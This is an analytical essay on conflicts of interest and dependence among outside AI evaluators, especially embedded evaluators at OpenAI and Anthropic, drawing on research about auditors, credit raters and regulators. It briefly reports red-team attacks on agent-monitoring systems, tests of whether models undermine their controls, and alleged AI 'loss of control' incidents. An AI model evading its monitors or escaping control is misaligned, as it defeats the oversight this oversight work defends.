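The Gujarat pollution auditors, whom the plants hired and paid, have already shown how fees can distort reports. Credit ratings are a useful second case because rating agencies employ skilled analysts and have valuable reputations to protect.

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. Agencies once sold ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

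When Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not, Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit quality, where it had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. Changes in economic conditions during those years can't easily explain why the gap closed, because they affected both agencies' ratings of a given bond.

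In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Matthias Efing and Harald Hau (2015) found that rating agencies gave better ratings to mortgage-backed and similar securities when the issuer brought them more work, and that this favouritism was stronger for very complex deals. AI evaluations are also complex, and are probably at least as hard for outsiders to check.

### Overseers who later join the industry

Unlike a fee, which goes to the evaluation firm, a job offer goes to the person who writes the report. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, examines US patent examiners who left for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. The examiners had granted roughly 10% to 20% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them.

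The examiners' leniency was strongest in years when firms were actively hiring. Firms recruiting examiners who already admired their work wouldn't explain that pattern. The extra patents the examiners granted also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them less often.

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts who went to work for a company they had rated gave it inflated ratings before the move, compared with other agencies' ratings of the same company. These analysts didn't inflate their ratings of other companies.

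However, the prospect of a job can also make overseers stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 SEC civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher than the rest, which suggests that they were showing off their skills to future employers rather than going easy to please them. Part of the sample did show some signs of leniency.

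Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) reports that investment banks were more likely to hire credit analysts whose ratings had proved accurate. Analysts also became more accurate when their chances of getting such a job improved.

These results are compatible if employers want different things. A law firm that hires a former SEC lawyer wants someone who can fight a case, and a tough record is good evidence of that. A company that hires the analyst who rated its credit has already benefited from the inflated rating. Leniency is more likely when the future employer is the company under review and profits directly from a mild report.

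AI evaluators face both pressures. A developer benefits from a mild public report on its own model, but it also wants to hire people who are good at finding faults. An evaluator could satisfy both wishes by telling the developer about every fault and then publishing a mild summary. This is less harmful than hiding the faults completely, since the developer can still fix them, but the public would depend on the developer to do so.

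### State and federal bank supervisors

Some overseers are lenient even when nobody offers them anything. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied American banks that state and federal supervisors take turns inspecting. Both apply the same rules and rate banks on the same five-point scale. A fixed schedule decides whose turn it is, so the researchers could compare how the two treated the same bank.

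Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and banks repaid less of the government's emergency aid.

The researchers looked for signs that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks and found none. Their leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy and, to some extent, with smaller budgets and fewer staff. A ban on later employment would therefore have done little to reduce it. A state that relies on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue could see the same leniency in its own inspectors, even honest ones.

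### The rules for AI evaluators

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluation organisations to have no owners or governors from the leading AI companies and no other significant business with them. They also want no payment or other reward to depend on the findings, and funding to continue when an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions, which would reduce the fear of losing repeat business.

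Anthropic's first arrangement of this kind doesn't seem to meet these conditions. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic will bring in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for their work directly. Accenture also has a separate partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and thinks that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

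The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes a voluntary standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes its main rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular ties, such as someone working on the evaluation while also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

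Bak-Coleman argues that this question misses the ties that matter most. An evaluator can truthfully answer "no" after leaving the developer last month, finishing a consulting contract last week or receiving a job offer this morning. Scientific journals usually also ask about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

He gives three examples. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of OpenAI's models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI, credits a former OpenAI employee, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention that he had worked there. A member of METR's team for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company.

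The last case is the closest to the evaluator in the $180,000 example. METR answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was correct, since discussing a job isn't the same as having one. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is a link to the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR had apparently told readers about a tie that the checklist didn't ask about. The example therefore shows a gap in the standard more than an attempt by METR to hide the tie.

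AEF-1's general rule on disclosing potential conflicts would probably cover all three cases if evaluators read it broadly. But it leaves evaluators to decide which of their own ties are relevant, and people are poor judges of their own bias. A specific question about the past four years and about current job talks would remove the need for that decision and would be easy to add.

Bak-Coleman also worries about evaluators' ties to rival developers. As he reads AEF-1, it forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't forbid a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose any shares a competitor owns in it. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control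 over the firm.

A rival's stake would be more likely to make an assessor too harsh than too lenient, so it isn't the usual kind of capture. It could still damage oversight, because OpenAI could dismiss an accurate but critical report as a competitor's work. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle this kind of conflict by letting guideline panel members with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

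### Donors with shares in AI companies

Many evaluators avoid taking developers' money by relying on donations. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that this only shifts the conflict of interest to the donors, because wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspect oil companies.

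Anthropic's investors and METR's donors have overlapped, at least historically. METR's published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. Much of the money that this fund directs comes from Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021, and Schmidt took part.

Its effect on METR's reports is much less clear. An investor who gives money to an evaluator may want the company to look good before it sells shares to the public, or may be worried about what the company is building. METR also has many other supporters, including the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, so any one donor may matter little. Bak-Coleman isn't a neutral observer either. He considers claims that AI could destroy humanity "crank claims", while many of METR's supporters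 take that danger seriously.

METR's rules deal with part of the problem. It takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones or at their direction. The wording of that rule on its website doesn't mention investors. METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the remaining ones in its assessments.

Bak-Coleman quotes a sensible test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy for deciding what to disclose. METR staff should imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks the links between donors, companies and evaluators fail this test. Reasonable people may disagree, but they can only judge the links if they know about them. They would need to know who the donors are and also which of them own shares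 in the company under assessment.

Donations have made METR less dependent on any one developer. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. With that much money and fewer than 50 full-time staff, METR can afford to lose a developer's free computing, although it would also lose the chance to study that developer's unreleased models.

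### Whether METR has gone easy on Anthropic

METR's published work provides some evidence against simple capture. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and question wording. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

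Anthropic still worked with METR after this criticism, giving it about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff from mid-August for the November assessment, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. METR published this shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

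The November finding is weaker evidence of independence than the May review, which contained something Anthropic presumably didn't want to hear. The November finding was awkward for a company that wanted a slower pace, but investors may have welcomed it, and one of Anthropic's co-founders wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Neither report can rule out a subtler bias, such as a few sentences softened by someone who hoped for a job. The studies of patent examiners and credit analysts could detect that kind of bias because they covered many comparable decisions. AI evaluators have published far too few reports for a similar study.

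METR's defenders can also point to the shortage of experts without ties to the industry. This is a good argument against banning all former employees from evaluations, but not against disclosure, which excludes nobody.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows several ways a principal can respond to these pressures, using the example of the evaluator whose lenient report would be worth $180,000. It assumes that half of all hidden faults are traced after five years. The effects of each response are also assumed, for illustration.

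| Remedy | Assumed effect | Penalty needed for honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | $610,000 |
| Two-year wait before joining the developer | The job comes two years later | $494,000 |
| The same wait | A lenient report also helps half as much | $247,000 |
| Disclosure of job talks | People trace three-quarters of hidden faults | $407,000 |
| Higher pay for evaluators | The job's advantage falls by half | $305,000 |
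| A second evaluator | 50% chance of promptly exposing the fault | $278,000 |
| Recusal | Someone without ties writes the report | None for this favour |

A cooling-off period makes overseers wait before they can join a developer they have checked. It does little if the developer reliably keeps a job open for a lenient overseer, but works better if the delay makes that job uncertain. The managers who appreciated the lenient report may have left by then, or the developer may no longer need the overseer's skills.

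Such rules also discourage people from becoming overseers. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, studies American federal officials, who face extra restrictions after leaving office if their salary was above a threshold. Many earned just below it. In the agencies where industry jobs were most attractive, about a third of regulators seem to have given up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restrictions. AI evaluators have even better outside offers, so a small evaluation firm with a long cooling-off period might struggle to hire anyone.

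Recusal is more precise because it applies only to people with a tie to the company under review. An evaluator who starts talking to Anthropic about a job could stop working on Anthropic and move to a report on another developer. This is easy at a large organisation but hard if only two people can run a test. The medical panels' compromise would suit such cases, with the specialist running the test and a colleague without ties writing the conclusions. Recusal also depends on evaluators disclosing that they are looking for a job.

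Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with the help of an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers suggested an average of about $16 when they had no conflict of interest, $20 when they had a hidden one and $24 when the guesser knew about it. Disclosure apparently made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough.

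AI evaluators have reputations to protect and colleagues who read their drafts, so they may behave better than anonymous advisers in laboratory experiments. But disclosure alone leaves readers to work out how much a job offer affected a report, which they can't do. Disclosure is more useful to a principal who can act on it, for example by asking the evaluator to step aside or choosing that report for a back-check.

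Higher pay makes the developer's job less attractive by comparison and helps with recruitment. But it is expensive. In the example, halving the job's advantage means paying this one evaluator an extra $900,000 over the years, and developers can respond by raising their own offers. Higher pay also doesn't address the fees that an evaluation firm hopes to earn.

A second evaluator helps because the developer has to win over both, and because each knows that the other's report may soon expose a fault it failed to report. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the benefit depends on who pays. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, a third large agency paid by bond issuers, grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Issuers could presumably take their business elsewhere if they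 disliked a rating.

Han Xia (2014) found the opposite effect when the new competitor was Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. After Egan-Jones began to rate a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more responsive to its credit risk. Egan-Jones had no need to please issuers, and its ratings made it easier to see when S&P was being generous.

An AI developer that hires several evaluators and can drop any of them may get milder reports than if it hired only one. A second evaluator is more likely to keep the first honest if a pooled fund chooses and pays the second, provided the developer lets both see the same evidence.

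## Evaluators sent to work inside AI companies

Most of the evidence about an AI model stays inside the company that built it. Outside evaluators usually test a model remotely, so they see how it responds to their tests, but not how it behaves when the company's own staff use it, which alarms it sets off or whether anyone investigates them.

Embedded evaluators work in an AI company's offices with some of the access its staff have. This should help with late failures because the early signs are often visible only from inside. The records of the Medicare break-in and of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises sat in company files for weeks or months before anyone read them. There may be many more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing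 a "loss of control".

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators on site can also ask the people who built a safety system how it works, follow up on odd answers and notice when a document doesn't match what they observe. Because they already know the systems and have the necessary permissions, they can trace the cause of a failure sooner. In the earlier formula, embedding raises the chance of tracing a missed failure (a) and shortens the wait.

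Evaluators work on site partly to meet the company's security concerns. The company could in theory give them the same access remotely, but thieves can steal login details sent over the internet. On site, the company can keep its laptops in a locked room, and may therefore be willing to show evaluators more.

### Who depends on whom

Embedded evaluators need the company's permission to enter, to see each system and, in many cases, to publish. The company can usually manage without any particular evaluator. OpenAI wrote in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant", which left the choice to OpenAI. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about it.

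METR got better terms for a study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. None of the four could veto the public report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each could leave the study silently before approving the release of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR found.

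METR is unusually frank about how its dependence on the companies affected its judgement. It relied on good relations with them, so it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but a principal would want to know whether METR applied the same standard to flattering ones.

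Embedding makes an evaluator better informed but also harder to check. The public depends on the evaluator because nobody else can repeat the work. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later, but a member of the public who doubts an embedded evaluator's report can't ask to read the same logs.

### The pilots and the September pledges

METR sent the first embedded evaluator in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues report that METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

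OpenAI hosted two such exercises that summer. The first was a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

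The two researchers found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. It later told the researchers it had fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary, released on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

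Over the same summer, METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that three researchers initially had two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far too much material for three people to read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as much less reliable than human researchers.

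On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general but promised less.

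Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, whose signatories set five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, disclose conflicts of interest and have full editorial control.
- Companies should host several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and should be able to talk to the company's board without a filter. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
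- Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether by suing them or by causing their funding to end.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

OpenAI published its own terms on 22 September, with four areas to examine and seven principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a weakness an attacker could exploit, but without a deadline it also allows the company to keep any finding quiet.

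### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators. According to the newsletter thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The three researchers think OpenAI is backing away from Altman's promise to give outside auditors employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that auditors were still haggling over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already made that promise, and nobody had a good answer.

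Both accounts could be true, since a company can have a valid reason to dismiss someone and also be retreating from a commitment. Without the evidence on what the three shared, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. But embedding evaluators is much less useful if staff are afraid to talk to them, and whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators, especially if they don't know exactly what they're allowed to share.

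### The four agreements of November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with three evaluation organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and with Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

| | Task | Time | Conversations with staff | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
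| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | With employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest some | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A first phase that covers this one run | Under arrangements agreed with OpenAI | Findings, after redactions |
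| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December | With researchers OpenAI provides | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging models during training | An ongoing collaboration | With OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its work | Findings as the work progresses |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

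Apollo's team of six working for four months amounts to 24 person-months, compared with about one and a half for the two researchers in the summer pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

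Apollo also accepted a restriction on publishing what it learns from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a true claim that has no written record to support it.

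Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on each request for more access. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The most important restriction for late failures is that Transluce can't publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally. A dangerous tendency may first appear in such a model, months before the public can use anything like it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so people above the company's managers will see them, but the public will depend on that committee to act.

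Goodfire's arrangement looks more like technical help than an inspection. It may still make models safer, since OpenAI's researchers can use Goodfire's findings straight away. thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. It is awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a possible buyer, though turning down that much money suggests that its owners value its independence.

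### Whether this is "employee-like access"

The agreements give evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce, one of the evaluators, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees properly. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

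OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Korbak calls Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" and says the company now wants to withdraw it quietly.

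The assessors' tasks may matter more than the missing Slack messages. As thezvi reads them, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though Amodei had given that as the purpose of embedding evaluators. A narrow task can still produce useful findings about a model, but an evaluator who studies only one training run is unlikely to notice problems like the slow review and late disclosure in the Medicare breach.

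The Straits Times reports that companies worry evaluators could take valuable secrets to rivals, and the worry is reasonable. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, and searching them at the door can't remove what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, logging what they open and making them wait before joining a competitor. They note that under strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival directly.

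This worry justifies limits on what evaluators take out of the building and where they work next. It is a weaker reason for the company to choose whom they interview about a safety system they are already examining, since those employees know nothing the evaluators aren't allowed to learn. A list of approved interviewees could still protect busy staff from interruptions, but it also lets the company steer evaluators away from its internal critics.

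An Anthropic employee initiated the March exercise with METR six months before Amodei's pledge, and METR's access for its November assessment also began before the pledge. Anthropic has therefore shown evaluators a good deal, but its first appointment under the pledge was Faculty, whose owner, Accenture, is also an Anthropic business partner. Faculty's work will be more convincing if Anthropic lets it publish unwelcome findings and gives the same access to an evaluator without commercial ties to the company.

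### Nuclear inspectors who work at the plant

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each site. Federal rules give these resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees. The operator must not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks it to. Operators pay fees to the NRC, but they don't choose the inspectors or decide what the inspectors publish.

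The NRC has long limited inspectors to seven years at one plant, up from five under an earlier rule, to stop them from growing too close to the people they watch. That limit may not last, because a May 2025 presidential order told the NRC to revise its reactor oversight and reduce unnecessary burdens.

Resident inspectors have still missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The damage had been growing for years, and rust and acid deposits had clogged filters so often that workers had to change them far more frequently than usual. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have identified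 the corrosion. The commission's inspectors had known about some of the symptoms but hadn't recognised how serious they were.

Davis-Besse resembles the failures that embedded AI evaluators should catch, because only people on site could see the early signs. The inspectors had the access they needed but probably lacked the specialist knowledge to connect a clogged filter to a hole in the reactor lid. An AI evaluator could just as easily see a strange log entry and not investigate it.

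Peach Bottom, where operators slept on duty, also had resident inspectors, but the NRC learned about the sleeping from a tip. Two inspectors can't watch every shift, so they depend on workers who are willing to talk to them. This is a strong argument against requiring AI evaluators to tell the company when one of its employees approaches them unexpectedly.

Resident inspectors may achieve more than these cases suggest, since the failures they prevent rarely make the news. American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. But owners also improved their equipment and training in those years, so it's unclear how much of the decline is due to the inspectors.

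### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

American aviation went further and gave the inspector's job to company employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to do so on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised employees while developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office supervising them had about 45 people.

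The representatives had full employee-level access, yet this didn't prevent two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the danger had shown up in a Boeing simulator as early as 2012. A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Some of the representatives knew about this result but did not tell the FAA.

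The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing's representatives, in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such representatives had once reported directly to the FAA, but under the newer system they reported to Boeing managers. They could see the warning signs six years before the first crash, but their careers depended on Boeing, which would have to pay for a delay.

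Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the representatives Boeing selects and assigns its own advisers to them, and the law forbids managers to interfere with the representatives' work. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't ended them, because the company could still influence its representatives' salaries and chances of being laid off.

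Embedded AI evaluators are better protected than Boeing's representatives because an outside organisation employs them. They are less protected than nuclear inspectors, who can enter a plant and report to the government even if the operator dislikes them.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

Guaranteed future access would most directly reduce the company's leverage over its evaluators. In the earlier example, a critical report raised the chance of losing a $300,000 contract by 50 percentage points. If a two-year agreement that the company can end only for a proven breach cuts that increase to 10 points, the evaluator's expected loss from reporting honestly falls from $150,000 to $30,000, and the late penalty needed to keep the evaluator honest falls from about $510,000 to about $100,000.

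A voluntary guarantee protects evaluators only as far as the contract does, and a company can meet the contract's terms while answering requests slowly. The nuclear rules avoid much of this problem because the operator needs a licence from the same regulator that sends the inspectors, but AI evaluators have no such backing. OpenAI and Transluce both intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second.

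A company gives up much less by letting evaluators state what it withheld. Readers can't distinguish a clean report from a censored one if the company can remove evidence secretly. When the evaluator can write that a redaction weakened the conclusions, readers will suspect the worst, so the company has a reason to redact only what it must. Evaluators in the summer pilot at OpenAI lacked this right, but the Apollo and Transluce agreements include it. Its main limit is that evaluators can complain only about evidence they know exists. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have the same access as comparable employees from the start, and the company to give a reason for each refusal.

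Evaluators also need someone to report to when they can't yet make their concerns public. Under its agreement, Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. A similar arrangement would have helped Boeing's representatives, but a board committee is still part of the organisation under review. Charnock and colleagues propose sending particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body if the company's own procedures fail. California already requires developers to send a state agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Because developers write those summaries themselves, direct reports from evaluators would be a useful check on them.

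Two teams that don't confer would reduce the public's dependence on a single report and provide an early estimate of how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team caught 6 of the second team's 10, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding other faults, the 12 it found are about 60% of the total, so there are about 20 faults in all. The teams have found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain.

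The estimate fails if the teams share notes, because their lists will then overlap almost completely and suggest that nothing is left to find. Even if the teams don't share notes, the estimate is probably too low, since some faults are hard for everyone to find. It also requires two teams with the right skills to examine the same systems. The November agreements give each assessor a different task, so more gets examined, but most of it gets no second opinion. A principal could assign a second team to the most important part of one assessment and leave the rest to a single team.

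Rotating evaluators addresses the friendships and habits that form during a long posting. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined almost 17,000 audits of factory working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. The factories may have improved between visits, so familiarity may not explain all of the difference. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, which is a reason not to replace evaluators too often.

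Rotating evaluators could lose a lot of expertise in AI, where each company has its own complicated systems. An evaluator who needs three months to learn them would spend half of a six-month posting doing so, but only an eighth of a two-year posting. Seven years would probably be too long in an industry where evaluators and developers' staff often know each other already. One option is to post evaluators for two years and replace half of the team each year, so that someone who knows the systems always works alongside someone who hasn't yet grown used to them.
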